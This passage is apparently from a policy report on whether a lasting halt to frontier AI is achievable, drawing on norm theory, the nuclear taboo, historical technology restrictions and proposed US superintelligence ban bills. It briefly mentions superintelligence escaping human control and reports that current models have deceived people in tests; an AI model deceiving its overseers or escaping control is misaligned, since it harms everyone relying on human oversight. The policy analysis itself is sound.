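Even if stigma took hold in the United States, a lasting halt would probably require other governments to share it. *Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how norms, which it defines as shared standards of proper behavior, spread between countries.

New norms start with advocates, whom Finnemore and Sikkink call norm entrepreneurs. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, campaigned for armies to spare the wounded and the people treating them, which led to the first Geneva Convention. If advocates persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and other governments adopt it quickly, partly because their leaders want a good reputation abroad. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

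Women's suffrage followed this pattern. After the Seneca Falls Convention in 1848, more than eighty years passed before twenty countries let women vote. About forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, including some whose governments faced no pressure at home. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that a norm rarely tips before about a third of countries have adopted it, which today would be about 64.

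For AI, which countries adopt a ban matters much more than how many do. Finnemore and Sikkink describe some states as critical because a norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Sixty countries with no frontier developers could prohibit superintelligence and change almost nothing, whereas the United States and China are probably both indispensable. The treaty against land mines spread even though the United States refused to join, but each country that gives up land mines makes some people safer regardless of what other countries do. If the danger is that people lose control of a superintelligence, a ban that leaves out the leading developer may not protect anyone.

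By this account, a norm against building advanced AI is still at the persuasion stage, since no government has banned frontier training. At a tipping point, several governments would adopt a ban without a strong campaign at home, and American or Chinese officials would find that they had to justify staying out. Finnemore and Sikkink treat such justifications as evidence that a norm exists. For instance, the United States felt it had to explain why it still needed land mines in South Korea.

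AI executives already explain at length why they are building something they consider dangerous, which suggests that some norm applies to them. It is probably a norm of caution, because their usual defense is that they will build it safely. That defense would sound absurd if the norm were against building it at all.

The theory is better at describing successful norms than at predicting them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that many norms never reach a tipping point, and that scholars can't yet predict which ones will. Campaigners against superintelligence can cite women's suffrage as a precedent, but supporters of many causes that failed could have done the same.

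### The taboo against using nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most encouraging precedent for restraining a powerful technology through moral revulsion. In 1945 they carried no particular stigma, and about 86% of Americans approved of their use on Japan. In the 1950s, many American officials expected them to become ordinary weapons. Yet no country has used one in war since 1945, and *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) attributes this partly to a taboo against using them first.

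She identifies four ways the taboo developed. Protest movements pressured governments. The Soviet Union attacked the legitimacy of weapons that gave its rival an advantage. Individual leaders acted on their own horror or doubts, as Harry Truman did when he halted further atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki. And each year without nuclear use made any later use harder to defend.

The protest movement against AI is small compared with the one against nuclear weapons. In 1950, about 500 million people signed a petition to ban those weapons, though communist organizations led the campaign and the Soviet Union had its own reasons for supporting it. The Statement on Superintelligence has about 134,000 signatures.

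Rivalry could also help stigmatize AI, since a country that fell far behind would have reason to call the leader's work illegitimate. So far, though, Chinese state media have treated the proposal to slow down, rather than the development itself, as hostile. Each release of a more powerful model also makes the next one seem normal, which makes a taboo less likely. A long pause might begin to reverse this, but a two-week pause is too short to make pausing customary.

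A taboo also needs a line that people can recognize. Tannenwald argues that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons wasn't obvious at first, and that people had to create it. Truman placed the bombs under civilian control, and in 1948 a United Nations commission defined a separate category of "weapons of mass destruction," which covered future weapons of comparable destructive effect. Governments could similarly choose a compute threshold and teach people to treat it as important. But most people can't tell whether a model is over the threshold, whereas they can easily recognize a nuclear explosion.

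The biggest difference is that the nuclear taboo prohibits using the weapons but not possessing them. Several countries have kept nuclear arsenals for decades without breaking it. A taboo against superintelligence would have to stop people from building it, because a system that escapes human control might do damage without anyone deciding to use it. The taboo against superintelligence would also have to form without an equivalent of Hiroshima, which showed everyone what the bomb did and left the world able to respond.

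It is uncertain how much the nuclear taboo achieved. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that deterrence alone can't explain the record of non-use and that luck also played a part. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) notes that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. Fear of retaliation must have helped deter at least some leaders from using the bomb. A government tempted to build superintelligence in secret wouldn't have that fear unless its rivals could detect the project and threatened to attack it.

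### People who condemn AI and keep using it

AI is part of far more people's daily lives than it was in 2023, which gives many of them a reason to resist a general condemnation of it. *The PR Backlash to Big Tech's Villain Era* describes public distrust of AI in detail but also says that AI has improved its author's life in many ways.

A campaign that calls AI systems evil will have to persuade some people who are fond of them as well as dependent on them. When OpenAI removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in August 2025, some users reacted as though they had lost a friend, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) cites earlier research in which people who had bonded with AI systems were distressed when someone harmed those systems.

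Supporters of AI also have a moral argument, based on hopes for medicine. If a more capable model could cure a disease ten years sooner, people who die in the meantime are victims of the delay. This argument may not move people who oppose AI on moral grounds, but it will probably move undecided voters.

But people sometimes vote to restrict products they use. In 2018, about 63% of California voters approved a ban on the sale of eggs from caged hens, which many of them had presumably been buying. They could have stopped buying the eggs on their own, but a law also bound everyone else. Someone who relies on AI at work because competitors do might support a rule that applies to all of them. However, the eggs had a close substitute, and voters may not think future AI has one.

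### A taboo on superintelligence alone

Campaigners could avoid much of this resistance by leaving ordinary AI alone. Voters already distinguish between the tools they use and systems that could escape control, and people judge uses of AI separately. In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?*, a representative sample of 587 Americans judged 100 applications, and their moral resistance varied predictably. This is compatible with de Mello and colleagues' finding that opposition to AI art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions reflected a single underlying attitude. The people who object most to one use may also object most to the others, while nearly everyone finds some uses worse than others.

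People can condemn one use of a technology and accept another. Many governments that oppose nuclear weapons, for example, still want nuclear power. Superintelligence would be harder to separate from ordinary AI, because the same companies would build both with the same chips, and the first superintelligent model might be sold as a better version of a product people already like.

A narrow taboo would also lose most of the anger that Miller was counting on. People are angry about fake pornography, lost jobs and data centers, and governments can deal with each of these without stopping frontier training. Marcus thinks that generative AI has done society more harm than good outside coding and a few other uses, but that some future form of AI might be great. A taboo on superintelligence would need nearly the opposite attitude. A broad condemnation of AI can use people's present anger, but it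 has to overcome their present habits, which a narrow taboo would leave alone.

The narrow version might be easier to establish among researchers than among the public. Finnemore and Sikkink describe how professions teach their members what to value, as medicine teaches doctors to put life first. Relatively few people know how to train a frontier model, so if enough of them came to see certain work as disgraceful, such as building AI that designs its own successors without human involvement, companies would have trouble replacing them quickly. Researchers could refuse this work while everyone else went on using chatbots. But AI researchers have no licensing body that could expel someone who did the work anyway, and AI systems might eventually be able to do it themselves.

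## Have societies ever held back a promising technology for decades?

Moral disgust is only one reason people have held back a technology. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies AI governance, has collected a long list of cases in which governments, companies or inventors delayed or gave up a technology that looked valuable. Some acted out of caution. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for "death dust," a radiological weapon, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Governments also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs they had started or considered. Other cases had little to do with danger. For centuries, hardly anyone in England built mechanized sawmills because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

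Maas thinks restraint is more common than it seems. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it and few people know about it. Other abandoned projects probably left no public record. When historians do find an abandoned project, they may assume that it would never have worked, though the people who gave it up might have feared it, wanted to honor a treaty or lost a fight with another government department. Anyone who uses famous technologies to estimate the chance of restraint will therefore guess too low.

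Lists of restrained technologies have the opposite problem, because the people who compile them go looking for restraint. Jeffrey Heninger's *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) argues from examples such as nuclear power, geoengineering and the cloning of elite soldiers that regulation could stop AI too, without a police state. Nobody has cloned a soldier, but the incentive must have been weak, since the clones would take about eighteen years to grow up. Such lists also tend to leave out failures. In 1139 the Catholic Church condemned the use of crossbows against Christians, but Christian armies kept using them. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software, but it spread around the world anyway.

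Some of the apparent successes are also doubtful. Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, but many historians now think the shoguns controlled guns without banning them, and that farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops.

Nobody seems to have compiled a list of every technology that a serious movement has tried to stop, including the failed attempts, which a researcher would need to estimate how often such campaigns succeed. Known restrictions can still show how long restrictions last, who bears the burden and what ends them. Six of the best documented have lasted from seven months to more than fifty years.

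### Nuclear power in the United States

American utilities almost stopped building nuclear reactors, even though they never lost the legal right to build them. Only two reactors started since 1978 have gone into service. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and work on them began in 2013. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission projected that nuclear power would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s.

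Protesters blocked individual nuclear plants from the early 1960s, beginning with one at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. They never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. But according to AI Impacts' case study *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), also by Heninger, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept adding safety requirements, some while plants were under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build and cost 9 times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger isn't sure whether activists intended this or whether regulators had no incentive to get plants built.

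Regulation wasn't the only thing that held back nuclear power. After the 1973 oil crisis, demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Interest rates also rose, and utilities were canceling reactor orders years before Three Mile Island. Nuclear power is probably partly an example of Barnett's third route to a lasting halt, in which rules become so strict that they amount to a ban, and partly a case of ordinary stagnation caused by slower demand growth and higher interest rates.

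Heninger also estimated what the country gave up. He supposes that under better regulation, reactors would have supplied another 20% of American electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. He puts the cost of this power at $20 per megawatt-hour less than coal and about the same as natural gas. The benefit then depends on which fuel the reactors replace:

| Fuel replaced | Direct saving per year | Climate damage avoided per year | Deaths from air pollution avoided per year |
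|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | $16 billion | $30 billion | 20,000 |
| Natural gas | Very little | $20 billion | 2,000 |

The $20 figure rests partly on a comparison with South Korea. Heninger starts from an American cost of $150 per megawatt-hour, about 80% of which ($120) is construction. South Korea builds reactors for about a quarter of the American price, which would cut the construction cost to $30 and the total to $60. This comparison probably overstates the effect of regulation, since Korean companies also saved money by building similar reactors repeatedly. The figures for coal are also increasingly out of date. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% to 20% between 2010 and 2022, largely because gas replaced it, so the estimates for gas are probably closer to what the country forgoes now.

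Even the larger saving is only about 4% of the $400 billion that Americans spend on electricity each year, which helps explain why there was so little pressure to change the rules. Coal and gas producers benefited from the rules. The people who lost most were those who died of air pollution, and neither they nor their families could know that a reactor would have saved them.

Germany and Italy rejected nuclear power openly, in response to accidents abroad. Italians voted against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and their government closed the last plants by 1990. A later government tried to bring it back, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, shortly after the Fukushima accident. Germany decided that same year to close its reactors and shut the last ones in 2023. The Japanese government has confirmed only one death from radiation at Fukushima, so the accident resembled a warning shot,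 a harmful incident that changes what people will support without being a catastrophe. But France kept getting about 70% of its electricity from reactors after the accident. Germany already had a Green Party that had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement, and a previous government had planned a phase-out, so the accident strengthened an existing campaign.

These decisions can be reversed too. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, and American policy has moved the same way. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Technology companies have signed nuclear deals to power AI data centers. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, describes deals ranging from simple purchases of power from large utilities to speculative, long-term agreements with startups.

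Many of the planned reactors may never run. The Capitol Forum's *Nuclear Won't Save the AI Buildout* points out that the United States doesn't yet make the new reactor fuel on a commercial scale and has no permanent site for highly radioactive waste. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* says the revival almost exclusively serves AI companies, and its supporters cite a race with China to justify weaker safety rules. The institute opposes the revival, but it is probably right about where much of the pressure comes from. Supporters of nuclear power had complained about overregulation for decades, and they gained much more influence once some of the world's richest companies needed the electricity.

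### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Europe restricted genetically modified (GM) crops by making them hard to approve. European governments stopped approving new ones in the late 1990s, and the European Union adopted its main law on them in 2001. Only one GM crop may be grown there today, MON810, a type of corn that resists corn borers. Since 2015, member countries have also been able to ban their farmers from planting approved GM crops. The US Department of Agriculture counted 19 countries that had banned MON810 in all or part of their territory (reproduced in Genetic Literacy Project, *USDA*, 2021).

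Europe's restriction on GM crops has held very well. By an earlier count, farmers in Spain and Portugal grew 102,000 hectares of GM corn, about 1% of the EU's corn area. Guerrero (2025), in *Biotechnology and Other New Production Technologies Annual*, expected almost 70,000 hectares in Spain in 2025, about 95% of the European total. Water shortages explain some of the decline, but MON810, the GM corn grown there, is also obsolete. Spanish companies and universities run few field trials of anything newer because they see little chance of selling it. After a quarter of a century, the restriction has left Europe with few companies that have a GM crop to lobby for.

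Europeans could put up with this partly because they restricted growing GM crops far more than using them. Spanish farmers feed their animals large quantities of GM soybeans and corn from the United States, Brazil and Argentina. Food manufacturers have removed most GM ingredients from products for people, mainly to avoid having to label them. The restrictions have helped foreign growers and organic farmers and hurt European plant scientists and some farmers, but shoppers have hardly noticed because supermarkets are still full.

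A new technique, gene editing, finally weakened the restriction. It can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the old GM law covered edited plants. On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament voted 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to exempt some of them, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026). The new law entered into force in July but won't apply until July 17, 2028, and the European Commission says the old rules continue until then. *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), a legal commentary on Verfassungsblog, calls the law the most radical change to these rules in three decades.

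The law keeps much of the restriction in place. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* explains that regulators will treat an edited plant like a conventional one only if its changes are limited and could have come from ordinary breeding. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make their own insecticide can't qualify, so the crops that Europeans originally fought over remain under the old rules. Member countries can still ban cultivation of plants with more complex edits.

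The distinction was hard to maintain partly because a laboratory often can't tell whether a small change came from editing or breeding. A compute threshold could be similarly hard to maintain if developers found a way to build dangerous AI with much less training compute.

### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, so that any child born from it can pass the change on. Hunt (2026) reports in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that 70 countries prohibit it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

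In the United States, the prohibition depends on a sentence in the annual spending law. Since 2015 Congress has forbidden the Food and Drug Administration to consider applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Congress must renew this provision every year, and has done so through several changes of party control. This is a real example of the endlessly extended pause that Barnett had in mind. Renewal has been easy because few people have had much to gain by stopping it.

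Couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely says editing embryos would help only "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of patients, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*. Some of those patients would still benefit greatly. One California couple got eight embryos with normal chromosomes from three rounds of IVF, but only three were free of the father's nerve disease. The couple want three or four children, and not every embryo leads to a birth.

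The strongest objection to embryo editing has been that it isn't safe, but this objection is getting weaker. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of DNA and can destroy a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter. In June 2026, researchers at Columbia University used it on early embryos and detected no damage to chromosomes, though they called clinical use premature (Hurt, 2026, *A New Gene Editing Technique May Reduce Some CRISPR Risks*). In the same article, Amander Clark, a biologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says she considered embryo editing a non-starter six years earlier but now thinks doctors may eventually be able to use it.

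Several companies have been founded to commercialize embryo editing. Two of them, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, closed within about a year of announcing their plans. The Center for Genetics and Society, which is critical of such work, attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, then started Origin Genomics. In September 2026 she showed NPR a New York laboratory where the company tests editing tools on donated embryos (*This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). A rival, Preventive, works in San Francisco. Neither company can legally start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, but both can do research that might persuade Congress to change the law.

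If gene editing proves safe, opponents will have to rely on other arguments, such as the fear that rich parents will pay for smarter or taller children, which better technology won't relieve.

### Biological weapons

Of the six, biological weapons are the only technology that governments have banned completely, by treaty, despite its military value. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited their use in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibited countries from developing, making or keeping them. President Nixon had already closed the American program in 1969. The United States gave up fairly little by doing so, because it had nuclear weapons and stood to gain if poorer countries gave up a weapon they could afford.

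The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its program. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on anthrax, smallpox and plague, many of them at an organization called Biopreparat that pretended to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the program only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

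The convention has no inspectors, so the Soviet government ran little risk of being caught. Inspectors would have struggled anyway, because a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system until the United States rejected their draft in 2001. No country now openly has a biological weapons program, though the US government has accused Russia and North Korea of running secret ones.

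The ban has worked well as a norm against use. Armies have very rarely used biological weapons since 1972, and no state boasts about having them. But for about twenty years the ban failed to stop development in one of the two countries that mattered most. An AI treaty would have to stop development as well as use, so the same record would be a failure.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists stopped some of the first experiments in genetic engineering. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter that asked researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, though no law required them to.

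About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under safety rules, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The pause had lasted about seven months. The US government issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 Americans with diabetes could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria, and the technique is now routine.

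The Asilomar pause was easy to start because a small group of scientists knew the field, trusted one another and had no products to lose. It was also easy to end, because the same scientists wanted to do the experiments and wrote conditions they could meet. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar when they paused some of their training in 2026. A politician who wanted to keep the Asilomar pause would have needed a law and some reason to distrust the scientists. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried this in 1976 and stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT, but let it resume within months, after a panel of citizens concluded that the research could proceed safely.

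### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance of these booms by flying military jets over Oklahoma City, producing more than 1,200 booms in six months. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over land. Maharishi (2026), in *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, says that public opinion surveys about noise influenced the decision.

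Almost nobody broke the rule, since thousands of people would have heard a violation. Concorde, the British and French airliner, had to fly its supersonic routes mostly over the ocean until it retired in 2003. Its makers lost potential customers and wealthy travelers lost a few hours on each trip, while everyone else was spared the noise. Supersonic travel also failed to spread because Concorde burned a great deal of fuel and carried only about 100 passengers.

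The ban came under serious pressure when companies found a way to fly faster than sound without the boom reaching the ground. At the right height and speed, the atmosphere bends the boom upward. The FAA had always allowed test flights with special permission, and as companies became more interested, the FAA (2021) clarified how to apply. In January 2025, a small aircraft built by Boom Supersonic broke the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. In effect, the exception for tests let the industry collect the evidence it needed to challenge the ban.

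In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land by December 3, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026). The agency didn't publish a proposal until July 2, 2026. The proposal would replace the ban with a noise limit because the agency now considers a complete prohibition an "unnecessary restraint" on American aviation, according to AVBrief's *New Rule Clears Way for Quiet Supersonic Flights*. The public could comment until August 17, so the ban lasted at least eight months past the president's deadline, even though he opposed it. The final noise standards aren't due until June 2027. In *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026), Beveridge & Diamond expects environmental groups to oppose the change.

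If the proposal becomes final, a ban of more than fifty years will end even though most people still object, as its supporters did, to sonic booms over their houses. The FAA banned supersonic flight because of the noise, and that reason disappeared once flying that fast no longer always caused it.

### How frontier AI compares

Four of these restrictions have lasted more than 25 years, so a halt of over ten years would not be unusual once governments adopted it. But these technologies differed from frontier AI in ways that probably made them easier to restrict. The ratings below are rough, and those for recombinant DNA describe the situation in 1974.

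| Technology | Military value | Commercial value | Visibility of harm | Capable actors | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | Low | High | High after accidents | Dozens of utilities, few builders | Very easy |
| GM crops (Europe) | Very low | Moderate | Low | Few seed companies, many farmers | Easy, but hard for some edited plants |
| Germline editing | Low | Low so far | Low before birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Hard |
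| Biological weapons | Moderate | Very low | High if used | Dozens of countries | Hard |
| Recombinant DNA | Uncertain | Uncertain, later very high | Low | Dozens of laboratories | Hard |
| Civil supersonic flight | Low | Moderate | Very high | Few manufacturers | Very easy |
| Frontier AI | High | Very high | Mixed | Few companies, mostly in two countries | Fairly easy for large training runs, hard for research |

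**Military value.** Of the technologies that societies have held back, only biological weapons are at all comparable to frontier AI in military value, and the Soviet Union violated the ban on them. Governments mostly let their armed forces keep using the others. The US Navy went on building submarine reactors after utilities had stopped ordering reactors, and the 1973 rule on supersonic flight covered only civil aircraft. These exemptions did little harm. Fighter jets, for example, could fly over deserts, where their noise disturbed few people. A ban on frontier AI that exempted the military could fail completely, because an army's superintelligence might be as hard to control as a company's.

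Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent for a lasting ban, because it shows that a rich country can forgo billions of dollars a year for decades. But AGI as Barnett defines it would be worth vastly more than cheaper electricity. Heninger replies that legislators don't know AGI will deliver that value, only that companies are promising it will, and the nuclear industry made grand promises too.

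This answer was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because many more people have since used AI at work and can judge some of its value for themselves. Maas also notes that past restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money along the way. AI companies can sell each new model while they work on the next.

**Visibility of harm.** AI has caused visible harm, including the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody has seen a superintelligence escape human control. The historical cases suggest that a technology can be restricted for a long time without visible harm. Europeans restricted GM crops for decades without clear evidence that eating them made people ill. The dangers of recombinant DNA were equally hypothetical but led to only a short pause. GM crops had organized opponents who could keep pressing the issue, whereas the scientists at Asilomar were nearly the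 only people involved in deciding how to handle recombinant DNA.

Frontier AI looks relatively easy to restrict in one respect, because it depends on so few companies and chip suppliers. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that stopping innovation in the leading country can slow a technology everywhere, because other countries find it easier to copy something that already exists. Nuclear power fits this fairly well, since an experimental molten salt reactor in China follows a design that American engineers tested in the 1960s. The argument is weaker for AI because China already has its own frontier developers, and because anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it much more easily than they could copy a power plant.

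**Ease of detection.** A large data center is about as hard to hide as a nuclear plant. Research into better algorithms is easier to hide, like embryo editing, which outsiders may discover only after the experiment is over.

None of the six restrictions covered a technology with both high military and high commercial value. Governments gave up biological weapons, which nobody could sell, and restricted civilian technologies that their armies did not need or could keep using. Frontier AI has both kinds of value, so the people who want to keep developing it include generals as well as investors.

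The older restrictions could also survive holdouts and violations. France kept its reactors, but that didn't make Germany's decision to close its own pointless for Germans. He Jiankui's experiment affected a few children, and other countries kept their laws. By contrast, a single violation of an AI ban could endanger everyone. Advocates can fairly say this gives every country a reason to enforce the ban, but it also means the ban has to work much better than most of the precedents did.

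Another difference is that people had good substitutes for nearly everything they restricted. Americans burned coal and gas, Europeans imported GM animal feed, most couples at risk could test their embryos, and airlines flew a little slower than sound. The United States still had nuclear weapons when it gave up biological ones. If a ban left today's AI models in use, they could partly substitute for more advanced ones, since companies could keep finding new uses for them for years. But existing models may not deliver the medical breakthroughs many people hope for.

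## What would it take to pass a halt in the United States?

A lasting halt in the United States would probably need an act of Congress, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have already proposed one. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop most frontier training at once and prohibit superintelligence permanently. Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, is the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on September 23, 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Both went to committee. The current Congress ends in early January, and any bills it hasn't passed will expire then, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress.

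### What the ban would cover

The bill starts with a pause on "advanced" systems, which generally means those trained with at least 10^25 operations. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune (adapt through further training) such a system, or deploy one that developers hadn't yet released. People could apparently keep using the models they already have. But if courts took "modify" literally, a company that found that hackers were using its model for help with attacks couldn't retrain it to refuse.

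The compute threshold is ten times the upper limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, so developers could still train models with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B required. A new secretary of artificial intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, and would have to lower it as better methods let developers do more with less compute.

The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. This would give the president a lot of influence over how long it lasted. A president who disliked the pause could appoint officials who agreed and have them issue weak rules within months, while one who liked it could take years to finish the staffing and rules. Federal departments nearly always have some vacancies, so companies would probably go to court over the "fully staffed" condition.

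Developers would then have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban on superintelligence would stay in force. An early summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would also have covered AGI. By September 23, the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, according to their press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

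A less prominent provision might matter more than either definition. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," such as the ability to deceive humans, change their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Current models have already deceived people in tests. A strict regulator could use this provision to reject nearly every new frontier model, while a lenient one could decide such deception was too minor to count. So the bill might produce a halt that met Barnett's standard or a pause of a year or two, depending on who ran the department.

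The bill's penalties are severe. A company could face legal action that forces it to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty," according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, about the same as for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could lose the right to work in the AI industry for ten years.

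### A weaker bill that might last longer

Sanders had proposed a different halt in March. His *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. He was its only Senate sponsor when he introduced it. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said in their joint release, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, that the bill is meant to slow AI down until democracy can catch up.

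| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI Data Center Moratorium Act |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop | Training, changing or newly deploying systems above 10^25 operations | Building or upgrading AI data centers |
| Would leave alone | Use of released models, apparently | Training in existing data centers |
| Would end when | A new department had its staff and safety rules | Congress passed further laws and expressly ended it |
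| Permanent ban | On superintelligence | None |
| Other countries | Seek agreements and use export controls | Ban chip exports for AI to countries without comparable laws |

Companies could keep training in their existing data centers, so the moratorium would slow frontier AI but not stop it. But it would be much harder to end than the pause in the ban bill, which a department could end without asking Congress. To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that required government approval of AI products, prevented job losses from AI, shared the industry's wealth with the public, and ensured that new data centers didn't raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Forty-one senators could block those laws. The moratorium would also stop most American sales of AI chips to foreign data centers, including those of allies, because almost no country has comparable laws.

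### Counting the votes

The midterms in November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers from January. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans, some in states as conservative as Kansas and South Carolina, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Soon after the election, National Law Review's *2026 Midterm Election* (2026) listed 54 Democratic senators, including independents, with Mississippi and Alaska still undecided. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, later counted 56, which implies they won both. He counts at least 250 Democrats in the House.

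| Chamber | Democrats | Votes to pass a bill | Republicans needed | Votes to override a veto | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 56 | 60 | 4 | 67 | 11 |
| House | At least 250 | 218 | None | 290 | Up to 40 |

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but 60 senators must first vote to end debate. The Senate figures depend partly on Alaska, where the Republican led in the early count in The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). If he won, a halt would need one more Republican senator at each stage than these figures show. The House figure could be a little lower than 40, because NDTV Profit's *US Midterm Election Results 2026* (2026) reports an NBC projection of at least 255 Democratic seats.

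An AI bill would need only four Republican senators to reach 60 votes, and Wiblin thinks it could probably get them. Overriding a veto would take about a quarter of Senate Republicans and a fifth of House Republicans, all voting against a president of their own party. Congress has overridden only about 7% of regular vetoes. It overrode Trump once in his first term, on the annual defense bill.

The arithmetic also assumes that every Democrat would vote for a halt, which is doubtful. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of her party's agenda from the first day. But in early December, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas belonged in a final bill. The leading proposals were safety standards, independent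 evaluation, incident reports and transparency rules. Lawmakers also hadn't settled whether a federal law should override state laws.

Congress has ways around the 60-vote threshold, but none suits a ban very well. The Senate can pass budget measures with a simple majority, but its rules exclude provisions that affect the budget only incidentally, as a criminal prohibition would. A very heavy tax on training compute might qualify, though Trump could still veto it.

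Lawmakers could also add AI provisions to a bill that the president can hardly veto, such as one that funds the government. Wiblin suggests using such a bill to pay for a stronger federal body to test AI models. Congress already uses a yearly provision to block edited embryos by denying the Food and Drug Administration money to review applications, but this works only because clinics need the agency's permission. AI companies don't need permission to train a model, so withholding money from a regulator wouldn't stop them.

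### The president and his party

Trump opposes a halt. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations in September, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. By executive order, he has set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models before release and has ruled out mandatory licensing.

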